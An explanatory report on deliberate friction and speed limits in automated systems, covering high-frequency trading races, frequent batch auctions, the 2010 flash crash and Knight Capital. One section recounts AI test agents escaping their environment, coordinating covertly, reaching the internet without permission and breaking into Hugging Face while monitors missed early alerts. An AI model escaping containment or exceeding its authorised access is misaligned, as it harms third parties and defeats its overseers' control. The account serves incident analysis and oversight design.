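# Deliberate Friction and Speed Limits on Automated Decision Loops

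## What is deliberate friction meant to achieve?

Deliberate friction is a delay, pause or limit that someone builds into a process on purpose. Road humps slow cars, and a notice period slows a dismissal. Exchanges, banks, software firms and regulators have applied the idea to computer systems that trade, pay, set prices and respond to one another with no person in between. Their pauses last from a few hundred millionths of a second to several days and serve two purposes. Some remove the reward for being slightly faster than a competitor, and others give people time to step in before harm becomes permanent.

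### Loops, latency and the response window

An automated decision loop is a system that observes, decides, acts and observes again without waiting for a person. An online shop's repricing software, for example, reads a rival's price for a kettle, applies a rule (stay 10 pence below, never go under £18), writes the new price to the shop's website, and then reads the rival's page again. If the rival runs similar software, the second reading already includes the rival's response to the new price, so each program's output becomes the other's input. People at the two shops set the rules and then take no further part.

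The speed gap is the difference between how fast an automated system acts and how fast the people responsible for it can notice, decide and intervene. If a loop makes one decision every 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), it makes 20 a second, and a supervisor who needs a minute to notice a problem will find 1,200 decisions in the log. A system's speed depends partly on latency, the time a message or order takes to arrive and be processed, which varies with distance, the cable or radio link and the receiving computer. High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to make very large numbers of very quick trades, reduce latency by placing their computers in the exchange's own data centre, as the National Bureau of Economic Research explains in *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

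The gap matters more when nobody can reverse what the system did. The shop can restore yesterday's kettle price in seconds, though it may have to honour orders placed at the wrong one. A bank can cancel a transfer that has not yet left the bank, but once a thief has withdrawn the money at the other end, it can do little except compensate the customer. Nobody can make a leaked document secret again. The response window is the time between an automated decision and the moment after which nobody can undo its effect. Often nobody chose its length, which depends instead on things like when a payment system settles or how long a company keeps its backups.

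### The instruments

Batching means collecting requests over an interval and handling them together. In a frequent batch auction, the stock-market version, an exchange gathers orders for a short fixed time and executes them at one price. Most exchanges use continuous trading, processing orders one at a time in order of arrival. A speed bump keeps continuous trading but delays some or all orders by microseconds (millionths of a second) to milliseconds.

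Trading halts are much longer and stop a market for minutes or more. A circuit breaker is a rule that triggers a halt automatically, for instance when a price falls by a set percentage. A cooling-off period is a fixed time during which a customer or a bank can still stop or reverse a transaction. The software equivalent is a time lock, code that prevents an approved change from taking effect until a set time has passed.

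A rate limit caps the number of actions a system may take in a given time. It can apply to password attempts, or to the emails an AI agent (an AI system that plans and takes a sequence of actions towards a goal using tools) sends and the purchases it makes. A rate limit can also restrict how often sellers change their prices. For example, a petrol station might have to keep the same posted price all day.

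### A small market

Financial markets have tried more kinds of friction than any other field, and some of their terms come up often. An exchange keeps an order book, the list of offers to buy or sell a share that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose a share is worth £10. A market maker, a firm that makes money by standing ready to trade with anyone, offers to buy it at £9.99 and sell it at £10.01. The 2 pence gap is the bid-ask spread. An investor who buys pays a penny more than the share is worth, and the market maker keeps that penny as payment for being ready to trade.

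Now news arrives that makes the share worth £10.05. The market maker tries to cancel its offer at £10.01 while another firm sends an order to accept it. If the order arrives first, the market maker sells a £10.05 share for £10.01 and loses 4 pence. This is adverse selection, the loss a market maker suffers by trading with someone who has better or faster information. Four ordinary trades at a penny each make up for one such loss. If there are only three ordinary trades for every loss, the market maker has to widen the spread to 2.5 pence to break even, and investors who had no part in the race pay the wider spread.

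Classic theory attributed adverse selection to private information that the market maker lacked. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attributed much of it to market design instead. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant, an exchange that handles messages one by one has to put one firm's message first, and that firm can profit by trading at an out-of-date price before its owner changes it. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured such races in nine weeks of message traffic from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. These records included the orders and cancellations that came too late, which ordinary market data leave out, so the researchers could identify losers as well as winners. Most commonly the winner beat the first loser by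 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average prize was about £2.

### Two aims

A pause can remove the reward for being slightly faster even if it is too short for a person to notice, because it only has to be long compared with the tiny differences in speed between competitors. Giving people time to act takes a much longer pause, at least as long as someone needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it.

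*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes how the American stock exchange IEX uses 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable to produce a delay of 350 microseconds. This delay can serve the first purpose but not the second, because a person waiting for a signal needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button, some 700 times as long.

As an example of the longer kind, suppose an accounts program pays a forged invoice at nine in the morning. The accountant reads the log at noon, needs twenty minutes to be sure the invoice is forged, and takes ten more to get through to the bank. The payment would have to be held for three and a half hours, so a ten-minute hold makes no difference. It would make a difference if the program also alerted the accountant's phone whenever a new payee appeared, because most of the three and a half hours passes before anyone looks.

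A longer delay does not by itself remove the reward for speed. If an exchange holds every message for exactly 350 microseconds and does nothing in the meantime, the fastest firm still arrives first, 350 microseconds later. The delay helps if the exchange uses it to correct out-of-date prices, or if it gathers the waiting orders and ignores which came first. A seven-day time lock on a change to a trading program gives everyone a week to read the change, but the fastest computer is still first to act when the week ends.

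Some measures both give people time to check information and reduce the advantage of speed. A trading halt gives traders minutes to check a rumour, and many exchanges then reopen with an auction at a single price, so nobody gains by being first. The wait a phone imposes after several wrong passcodes is a measure against speed, since fast guessing is the main advantage of a thief's computer.

In the table below, the entries for trading and Bitcoin come from published figures. The entries for people are rough orders of magnitude and vary a great deal with training, time of day and how clear the signal is.

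| Time scale | An event of that length | Who or what can react |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 microseconds | Usual winning margin in the London races that Aquilina and colleagues measured | Specialised trading computers at the exchange |
| 350 microseconds | The IEX delay | The same computers, and the exchange's own software |
| 8.5 milliseconds | Microwave round trip between Chicago and New York, in Budish and colleagues | Trading systems in other cities |
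| About a quarter of a second | A simple human reaction | A person already watching, with one button to press |
| Seconds to a minute | A short alarm | An operator with a prepared stop switch, who will not yet know the cause |
| About ten minutes | Average interval between new blocks of Bitcoin transactions, in Ohm and Frankle | A computer network spread over the world, which needs the time to agree on one record; a team on call |
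| Hours | A working day | A bank's fraud department, managers, engineers who can find the fault |
| Days | A cooling-off period | Customers who read their statements, boards, regulators, courts |

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known precedent for deliberate friction is the tax on currency exchange proposed by James Tobin, an economist at Yale. Tobin observed that money crosses borders far faster than goods and workers do, and that prices in financial markets move far faster than wages or the prices of goods. Governments therefore had to adjust their economies to flows of money before goods, workers and wages could respond. In *A Proposal for Monetary Reform*, a 1978 address that the *Eastern Economic Journal* reprinted in 2003, he proposed the tax to "throw some sand in the wheels of our excessively efficient international money markets". He had first suggested it in lectures in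 1972, when by his own account it drew little response.

Tobin's "sand" was a uniform tax on every currency conversion. An investor who sends money abroad and brings it back pays the tax twice, so a 1% tax costs about 2% per round trip. If the money stays abroad for a fraction *t* of a year, the foreign investment has to yield about 2/*t* percentage points a year more than a domestic one to cover the tax. Tobin gave the figures for one year (2 points) and three months (8 points). For an overnight trip, the difference is more than 700 points. The tax therefore weighs most on the shortest round trips, although it doesn't delay any trade.

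In *A currency transactions tax, why and how* (1996), Tobin argued that the tax would let interest rates differ between countries, so that each central bank could respond to conditions at home. This aim is closer to giving people time to act than to stopping a race. *Why the Tobin Tax Can Be Stabilizing*, a Levy Economics Institute paper, argues that the tax could steady markets by making traders react more slowly to price changes, not by reducing trading volume. Davidson (1997), in *Are Grains of Sand in the Wheels of International Finance Sufficient*, had already objected that at the rates usually proposed the tax would hardly deter short-term speculation and would probably deter real trade more. The effect on speculators depends largely on the gain they expect. A two per cent tax would deter someone chasing a small difference in overnight interest rates, but not someone who expects a currency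 to lose a tenth of its value next week.

Ohm, a law professor, and Frankle, then a doctoral student in computer science, came to the subject from software, where programmers learn from their first course to avoid waste. They collected examples of systems that waste time or computing power on purpose, including the IEX cable, the passcode lockout and Bitcoin's compulsory puzzles. They define a desirably inefficient system as one that does worse than it could on a basic problem, such as passing orders to an exchange, in order to solve a related "enhanced" problem, such as making the exchange fair. They concede that an economist would call this an efficient solution to a different problem. Unlike the basic problem, the enhanced problem requires someone to judge whether the system has solved it. People can therefore disagree about the answer, and high-frequency traders maintain that IEX is the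 unfair party.

Ohm and Frankle expressly leave out systems that only slow a computer to human speed. Their example is a racing game, which a computer could finish almost instantly but which runs slowly so that someone can play it. Read strictly, this excludes a delay whose only purpose is to let a supervisor keep up. A hold on suspicious payments is harder to place, because whether the customer meant to pay is also a matter of judgement. Ohm and Frankle also suggest long delays to regulators, including a "server on Mars" rule that would make a service respond as slowly as if its computers were on another planet. They like this rule because a regulator can adjust the delay, from 1.3 seconds for the Moon to eight hours for Neptune. An hour's delay on face recognition would make it useless to a predator trying to identify a child in a playground, but leave it usable for purposes that can wait.

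In *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview in the online magazine Speculative Friction, the legal scholar Brett Frischmann says friction gives people "time and opportunity to think for themselves", and he wants more of it in the AI tools that doctors and students use. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue that friction is never worth having for its own sake. They ask six questions of any proposal: what kind of friction it creates, how that friction changes the behaviour of the people who meet it, how the design produces it, what it is for, when it applies, and who decides. Their comparison of a road hump with a police sobriety checkpoint shows why the purpose needs stating. Both slow traffic, but the hump lets every driver through at a lower speed, while the checkpoint stops drivers to find those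 who should not be on the road.

Most of Frischmann and Benesch's cases concern a person who is about to click on something. In an automated loop, the delay falls on a machine, which will do the same thing a minute later unless it receives new information or somebody intervenes. Who decides also matters because delays burden some people more than others. Frischmann and Benesch note that a road hump slows the ambulance as well as the speeding driver. A trading halt also holds up a pension fund that has to sell today to pay its members.

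## How do people lose control when machines act faster than they can respond?

People may lose control of a machine because it finishes its task before they understand what it is doing. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) makes this argument in the journal Science. It is a version of a December 1959 lecture by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Wiener was disputing a common assumption of the 1950s, that a machine can do only what somebody has put into it and its owner can therefore always step in and correct it. He accepted that people may eventually be able to work out why any machine did what it did, but said this may happen long after the machine has finished, when their criticism is no longer of any use. Because human action is so slow, he wrote, "our effective control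 of our machines may be nullified". For example, a car may hit a wall before its driver has time to see the wall and brake.

Wiener thought people could lose control of a machine even with a working off switch. He compared paralysis with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An operator is in a similar position if the machine takes in data faster than he can, because he could stop it but does not know when he should. Wiener also retold the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water until the house floods. If the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

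Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be quite sure they gave it the purpose they want. Deliberate friction is a different remedy, meant to give people enough time to interfere if the purpose turns out to be wrong.

### Time to respond

Suppose people need time *T* to notice a problem, decide what to do and intervene, and a mistake can be undone only within a response window *W*. If *T* is shorter than *W*, people keep control and can undo even the first mistake. If *T* is longer, and the system makes *r* mistakes a minute, then about *r* × (*T* − *W*) mistakes can no longer be undone by the time anyone acts.

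For example, a faulty stock program at a warehouse places one wrong order a minute, and the supplier dispatches each order an hour after receiving it. The manager notices after 40 minutes, spends 15 deciding that the program is at fault, and needs 10 more to reach the supplier. By then, 65 minutes have passed and about five orders have left, so she can cancel the other 60. If the supplier dispatched orders at once, she would be too late to cancel any of them.

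A rate limit lowers *r*, and a cooling-off period lengthens *W*. An alarm, such as the alert to the accountant's phone, shortens *T*, though it isn't a kind of friction. In very fast systems, *W* is close to zero for any single action, so people can at most stop the flow of actions.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At 2:32 an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track an index of 500 large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When high-frequency firms began passing the contracts quickly among themselves, trading volume rose, and the program sold faster. How much of the fall this explains is still disputed.

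At 2:45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago exchange's "stop logic" software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. The software acts when a chain of automatic orders is about to push the price too far. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause let traders enter, change and cancel orders, which ultimately led to the rally. Prices did recover after the pause, but CME was praising its own safeguard, and a single afternoon cannot show whether prices would have recovered without it.

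Nobody can find out in five seconds why a market is falling. The exchange's software detected the fall and intervened, and the people and programs that returned with orders did so without knowing the cause. The staffs of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

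The pause applied only to the futures. Shares kept trading, and some sold for a penny because market makers had left token offers in the order book at prices they never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, in effect letting people respond after the time to do so had passed. CME wanted a ban on token offers and uniform rules, set in advance, for cancelling clearly mistaken trades. Without such rules, traders who don't know which of the day's purchases will stand have good reason to stop buying. Regulators also introduced new circuit breakers for individual shares.

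### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute. The SEC described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm.

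The fault dated from 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it in the router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Part of the function counted the shares already bought, so that the router would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one, and no second technician checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

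The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received orders with the reused setting and, with no working counter, kept sending smaller orders long after it should have stopped. From 212 customer orders, the router produced some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display it. By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had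 sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. At that average pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse because those servers still had the old function, and more orders now triggered it.

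Knight's staff could not have reversed the trades, since *W* was almost zero. They could have shortened *T* by disconnecting first and investigating afterwards, and an automatic limit on the router would have needed no staff. The SEC argued that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", but it also found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

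### What OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Each step was quick, but the warnings were spread over weeks. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, except those of the exchanges between the two companies on 16 and 20 July, which come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

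| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unplanned message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp the significance of such messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
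| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and made repairs |
| 7 July | Nothing new | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | Hugging Face shut the intruders out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI got in touch about it, unaware that its own agents were responsible |
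| 19 July | An alert showed suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that it already had | OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely source, and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face dated the start of the attack to 9 July, according to Fortune (2026), whereas OpenAI places the break-in to its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Either way, on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, about two weeks before the damage. OpenAI began stopping the tests 54 days after its team first saw something wrong.

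Hugging Face did better with less warning. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Different staff members had seen different signals, and on 5 July the responders dealt with a compromised service without recognising that agents were cooperating through it.

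At OpenAI's request, METR, an institute that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis covers only 7 to 13 July. It therefore starts after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of those earlier weeks.

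OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's plan includes alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and pausing the work automatically if the problem stays unresolved. This reverses the default at Knight, and at OpenAI in June, where the system kept running unless a person decided to stop it. The new rule might not have helped on 27 June, when the responders had looked at the alert, found an explanation and judged that the test could go on.

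### Giving up control by reasonable steps

Knight and OpenAI each lost control of a system on a single day, but a company can also lose control over several years without any accident. Suppose the owner of one of the two online shops with repricing software approves every price herself each morning. Her rival's software undercuts her at five past nine, and she loses that day's bargain hunters. So she lets her own program make changes of up to 5% without asking. Later she approves only prices below what she paid for the goods, and later still she just reads a summary on Fridays. Each step saves her time and looks safe because the prices have been sensible so far. She can still switch the program off, but she no longer follows its pricing closely enough to know when she should.

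A high volume of decisions also gives firms a reason to cut back on human checks. If checking a payment takes three minutes, one person can check 160 in an eight-hour day. A firm whose agents propose 1,600 payments a day needs ten people to check them all, while a competitor that checks only the largest tenth needs one. Unless the errors it misses are expensive, the competitor has lower costs and can charge less.

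In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) described the early part of this process. Shoppers have so far mostly used AI agents for recommendations and bought the goods themselves, but technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate the purchase too. Trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, though she expects this could change quickly. Relying on a human in the loop for every agent action, she said, "is unlikely to be realistic", and the authorities may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. She did not estimate what human checking would cost. Because her remark is about checking every action, it leaves room for a person to approve the few that are large or hard to reverse.

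People can also lose control when agents from different organisations interact. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that these interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. A shop owner, for example, can switch off her own program but not the rival program it is reacting to. Reid and colleagues also warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene", meaning that cases arrive faster than people can deal with them.

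Careful firms do not always lose to fast ones. Customers will pay for slower service where mistakes are expensive, and a rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of being careful. The SEC adopted such a rule for American brokers in November 2010, requiring automatic controls to block mistaken orders before they reached the market. Knight was supposed to have been complying for a year when its router failed in 2012. Its competitors also had to pay for controls, so competition is a poor excuse for what happened at Knight.

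### Is speed really the cause?

In April 2011 Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the cheapest new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, cost more than $1.7 million on Amazon. Only two sellers listed new copies, and he watched their prices for several days. About once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.99830 times the second's, slightly undercutting it, and the second seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller charged more because it did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in.

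Each rule was sensible alone, but together they raised the price by nearly 27% in every round (1.270589 × 0.99830, or about 1.268). At that rate a price doubles about every three days, and a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price was back to about $106, presumably because someone had noticed.

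People can also lose control of slow machines. This loop was slow and ran for weeks, and a weekly check would have caught it because the price grew about fivefold each week. The sellers lost control because nobody was looking, so *T* had no limit. Wiener gives a similar example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped.

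The faster an automated system acts, the more closely someone has to watch it. If the two programs had each repriced the book once a second, its price would have gone from $100 to $23 million in under a minute, and a weekly check would have been useless. Speed also affects the size of the loss. If Knight's router had sent its orders at a hundredth of the pace, the same fault and the same 45 minutes of confusion would have produced about 4 million unwanted shares instead of 397 million, and the loss might have been closer to $5 million than $460 million.

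People may lose control because of the scale of machine activity rather than its speed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face. A supervisor who gave each one ten seconds would need 194 hours, nearly five working weeks, even if the agents had typed at human speed. Hugging Face counted some 17,600 actions by the attackers, most of them failures. It named the volume of evidence that defenders must interpret as one difficulty, along with the speed at which an agent replaces a failed attempt.

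Delaying every message by an hour gives the supervisor an extra hour but leaves the same number of messages to review. Capping the number of messages reduces that workload, though overloaded reviewers may still not use the time well.

Opacity is the other rival explanation, and it accounts for much of what happened at Knight. The obsolete function had been in the router since 2003, so the firm had nine years to remove it. On the day, the account where the shares piled up also held positions from other sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. At OpenAI, too, the delay came mostly from not understanding the alerts. If nobody can interpret what a system is doing, slowing it down limits the damage per hour but does little else to help.

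Stopping a system takes less understanding than repairing it. Knight's staff did not need to know about Power Peg to see that an account with a $2 million limit held far more than that. But the router carried about 1% of all trading in listed American shares, so disconnecting it would also have stopped orders from customers who had done nothing wrong. Without a rule set in advance, someone would have had to decide to disconnect it within minutes, based on one alarming figure.

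## How do frequent batch auctions remove the reward for speed?

A pause of a tenth of a second is enough to change who wins a race between trading firms, though Knight's staff would have needed minutes. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, ten times a second.

### Why equal speed does not protect a market maker

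The argument for frequent batch auctions starts from a model that leaves out most of what makes market making risky. Nobody has private information, every trading firm sees the same public signal of a share's value at the same instant, and all the firms have equally fast equipment. Under these conditions, competition between market makers should reduce the bid-ask spread to zero.

The bid-ask spread stays above zero because every jump in the signal starts a race to snipe the market maker, meaning to trade against its outdated quote before it can cancel. Suppose the market maker and *N* − 1 rivals send messages that arrive together, and the exchange is equally likely to process any of them first. The market maker is then sniped with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 90% when *N* is 10.

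Take the £10 share again, with news that moves its value by 5 pence and three ordinary investors trading for each piece of news. Let *h* be half the spread in pence. The market maker earns 3*h* from the three investors, and nine times out of ten it then loses 5 − *h* to a rival. Each of the nine rivals gains 5 − *h* one time in ten. Any firm can take either role, so the spread settles at the level where both pay equally well:

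3*h* − 0.9 × (5 − *h*) = 0.1 × (5 − *h*)

The two fractions add up to one, which leaves 3*h* = 5 − *h*. So *h* is 1.25 pence and the spread is again 2.5 pence. With twenty firms, the fractions would be 0.95 and 0.05, and the spread would be the same.

At that spread, each of the ten firms makes 0.375 pence per piece of news, or 3.75 pence between them, which is what the three investors paid above the share's value. Firms keep spending on speed as long as it is profitable, so in the model the whole 3.75 pence goes on cables, chips and engineers. Cheaper equipment would not help investors, because more firms would join the race until spending on speed used up all the profit again.

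Sniping also makes markets thin. A market maker that offers 10,000 shares instead of 100 loses a hundred times as much when a rival snipes the offer, but it does not earn a hundred times as much from investors, because few of them want to trade 10,000 shares at once. It therefore offers fewer shares, and large investors push the price up with their own buying.

The firms would be better off if none spent money on speed, since each would still win its share of the races. But any firm that held back while the others invested would lose every race, so they all invest. Budish, Cramton and Shim compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

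### Prices in Chicago and New York

To show that such races happen, the three economists compared the E-Mini future, which trades in Chicago, with an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade on the stock market) that follows the same index and trades in New York. The two prices move almost as one over a day, an hour or even a minute, but the link weakens sharply over very short periods. In 2011 the median correlation between their price changes was about 0.10 over 10 milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond, on a scale where 1 means they moved in step and 0 means they were unrelated.

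On 9 August 2011, at 1:51 p.m. Chicago time, the future jumped by about 2.5 index points while the fund's price did not move. Anyone who bought the fund and sold the future at that moment could make an easy profit when the prices realigned a fraction of a second later. Such chances averaged roughly a thousand a day, and Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated their total value at about $75 million a year.

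From 2005 to 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, so a firm that was easily fast enough in 2005 would have missed most of them in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, or $4 on a futures contract covering about $56,000 of shares at the prices of that August day. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. Competition would ordinarily have reduced the profit as more firms pursued it, but here it only raised the speed needed to earn the same amount.

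In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish (2023) wrote that in 2010 a company called Spread Networks spent $300 million on a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it obsolete. He also listed other races for speed, including races to trade the same share across American exchanges and to trade first after a company or the central bank publishes news. Economists generally hold that nobody can beat the market with information that everyone has, yet in these races prices are, as Budish put it, "extremely easy to predict in the extremely short run".

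These results cover one pair of investments in a period that ended in 2011. They show that the reward for speed persisted through six years of competition, but not how much of all trading consists of races. Researchers could measure that only later, with better data.

### How the auction works

The exchange divides the trading day into short intervals of equal length. During an interval, traders send orders that state a number of shares and the worst price they will accept. They can change or withdraw an order until the interval ends, and they can't see each other's orders.

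When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares buyers want and how many sellers offer at each possible price. It finds the price at which the two sides balance and executes every trade at that price. If several prices balance them, it can use the middle one. It then publishes the result and the unfilled orders, which carry over to the next auction unless their owners withdraw them.

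Suppose six orders arrive in one interval.

| Order | Shares | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 300 | Pays up to £10.04 | Buys 300 |
| Buyer B | 200 | Pays up to £10.02 | Buys 100, and 100 carry over |
| Buyer C | 400 | Pays up to £9.99 | Buys none |
| Seller D | 200 | Accepts £9.98 or more | Sells 200 |
| Seller E | 200 | Accepts £10.02 or more | Sells 200 |
| Seller F | 300 | Accepts £10.03 or more | Sells none |

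The computer compares the two sides at each price:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9.99 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| £10.01 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| £10.02 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| £10.03 | 300 | 700 | 300 |

The auction clears at £10.02, and 400 shares trade. A was willing to pay £10.04 but pays £10.02, and D would have accepted £9.98 but receives £10.02. B's limit is exactly the clearing price, so B's order is only partly filled. If several buyers had bid £10.02, the exchange would have needed a rule for dividing the remaining 100 shares among them. Budish, Cramton and Shim would fill orders left over from earlier intervals first, but would give no priority to orders that arrived earlier within the same interval.

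In a continuous market, the outcome would depend on which orders arrived first. If D's order arrived at an empty exchange and C's came next, C would buy 200 shares at £9.98, although C is the least eager of the three buyers. If A's order was already waiting when D's arrived, D would sell at £10.04. The six orders could arrive in 720 different sequences, and the auction would give the same result for all of them.

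### What a head start is worth

Suppose news now raises the share's value from £10 to £10.05 while a market maker has an offer in the auction at £10.01. The market maker usually has plenty of time to withdraw the offer before the interval ends. Even if it doesn't, it may lose nothing, because the nine rivals who want those shares must compete on price rather than speed. A rival who bids £10.02 loses to one who bids £10.03, and the bidding continues until the price is at or close to the share's new value of £10.05. Two rivals are enough for this, provided they see the news in time and do not collude.

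A faster firm still gains something if only it can react to news before an auction. Suppose a slow firm needs 300 microseconds to react, a fast firm needs 200, and the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. Only the fast firm can react in time if the news arrives between 300 and 200 microseconds before an auction. That window is 100 microseconds long, or 0.1% of the interval. If the news arrives earlier, both firms react in time, and if it arrives later, both must wait for the next auction.

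Let *d* be how much sooner the faster firm can react than the slower one, and let *T* now stand for the length of the interval. If news is equally likely to come at any moment, the faster firm is the only one able to act on it before the auction in a fraction *d*/*T* of cases, whereas in continuous trading it would win every time.

| Speed advantage | Auctions every millisecond | Auctions every 100 milliseconds | Auctions every second |
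|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 100 microseconds | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 milliseconds (one way on the Spread Networks cable) | 100% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

Frequent auctions reduce what firms are willing to pay for speed. In the continuous market described above, each of the ten firms could spend 0.375 pence per piece of news on speed and still break even. Suppose auctions run every 100 milliseconds and one firm buys the same equipment, making it 100 microseconds faster than the others. It catches an out-of-date offer once in every thousand pieces of news. Even if it makes the full 5 pence each time, its average gain is 0.005 pence per piece of news, a seventy-fifth of what the equipment costs. So no firm buys the equipment, market makers no longer need to charge for being sniped, and in the model the spread falls to zero.

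In a real market, the spread would not close completely. Market makers also lose to people with private information, such as a fund that has studied a company for months, and they have to pay for their offices and cover the risk of holding shares. An auction removes only the losses that come from public news and the order in which messages arrive.

A tenth of a second is too short for a supervisor to act, so any benefit to stability comes from how the machines operate. The exchange's computer has a fixed time to work out each result, so a flood of messages is less likely to leave it with a backlog. Programmers have less reason to leave out safety checks to save microseconds. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim also suggested that deeper markets would be less prone to small flash crashes. That is plausible, but it is a prediction from their model.

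### How much trading is racing?

In 2016 Bill Harts, who led a lobby group for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. Nobody could disprove this at the time because researchers had measured particular trades, such as the one between the index future and the fund, but could not tell how much of the market they represented.

Aquilina and colleagues filled the gap with their London message records. Two of the three authors worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, and they obtained the records through a legal request to the exchange. The sample held 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest listed companies, according to the NBER. The exchange had recorded, to the microsecond, when each message reached the outer edge of its computer system.

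A race appears in the records when several firms try to trade at a price, or to cancel an offer at that price, at almost the same moment, and only some succeed. To estimate the value of winning, the researchers compared the race price with the market price shortly afterwards.

An average company among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Races accounted for 22% of the value traded, or 44% under the broadest definition, which counted messages within a window of up to 3 milliseconds as a race. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. In about a fifth of races, the winner was losing money one second later.

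Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, because they were usually racing one another. They did about 80% of the trading against existing offers in races but had posted only 42% of the offers that were taken. Other participants had posted the rest, so much of the money went from slower firms to the fastest ones.
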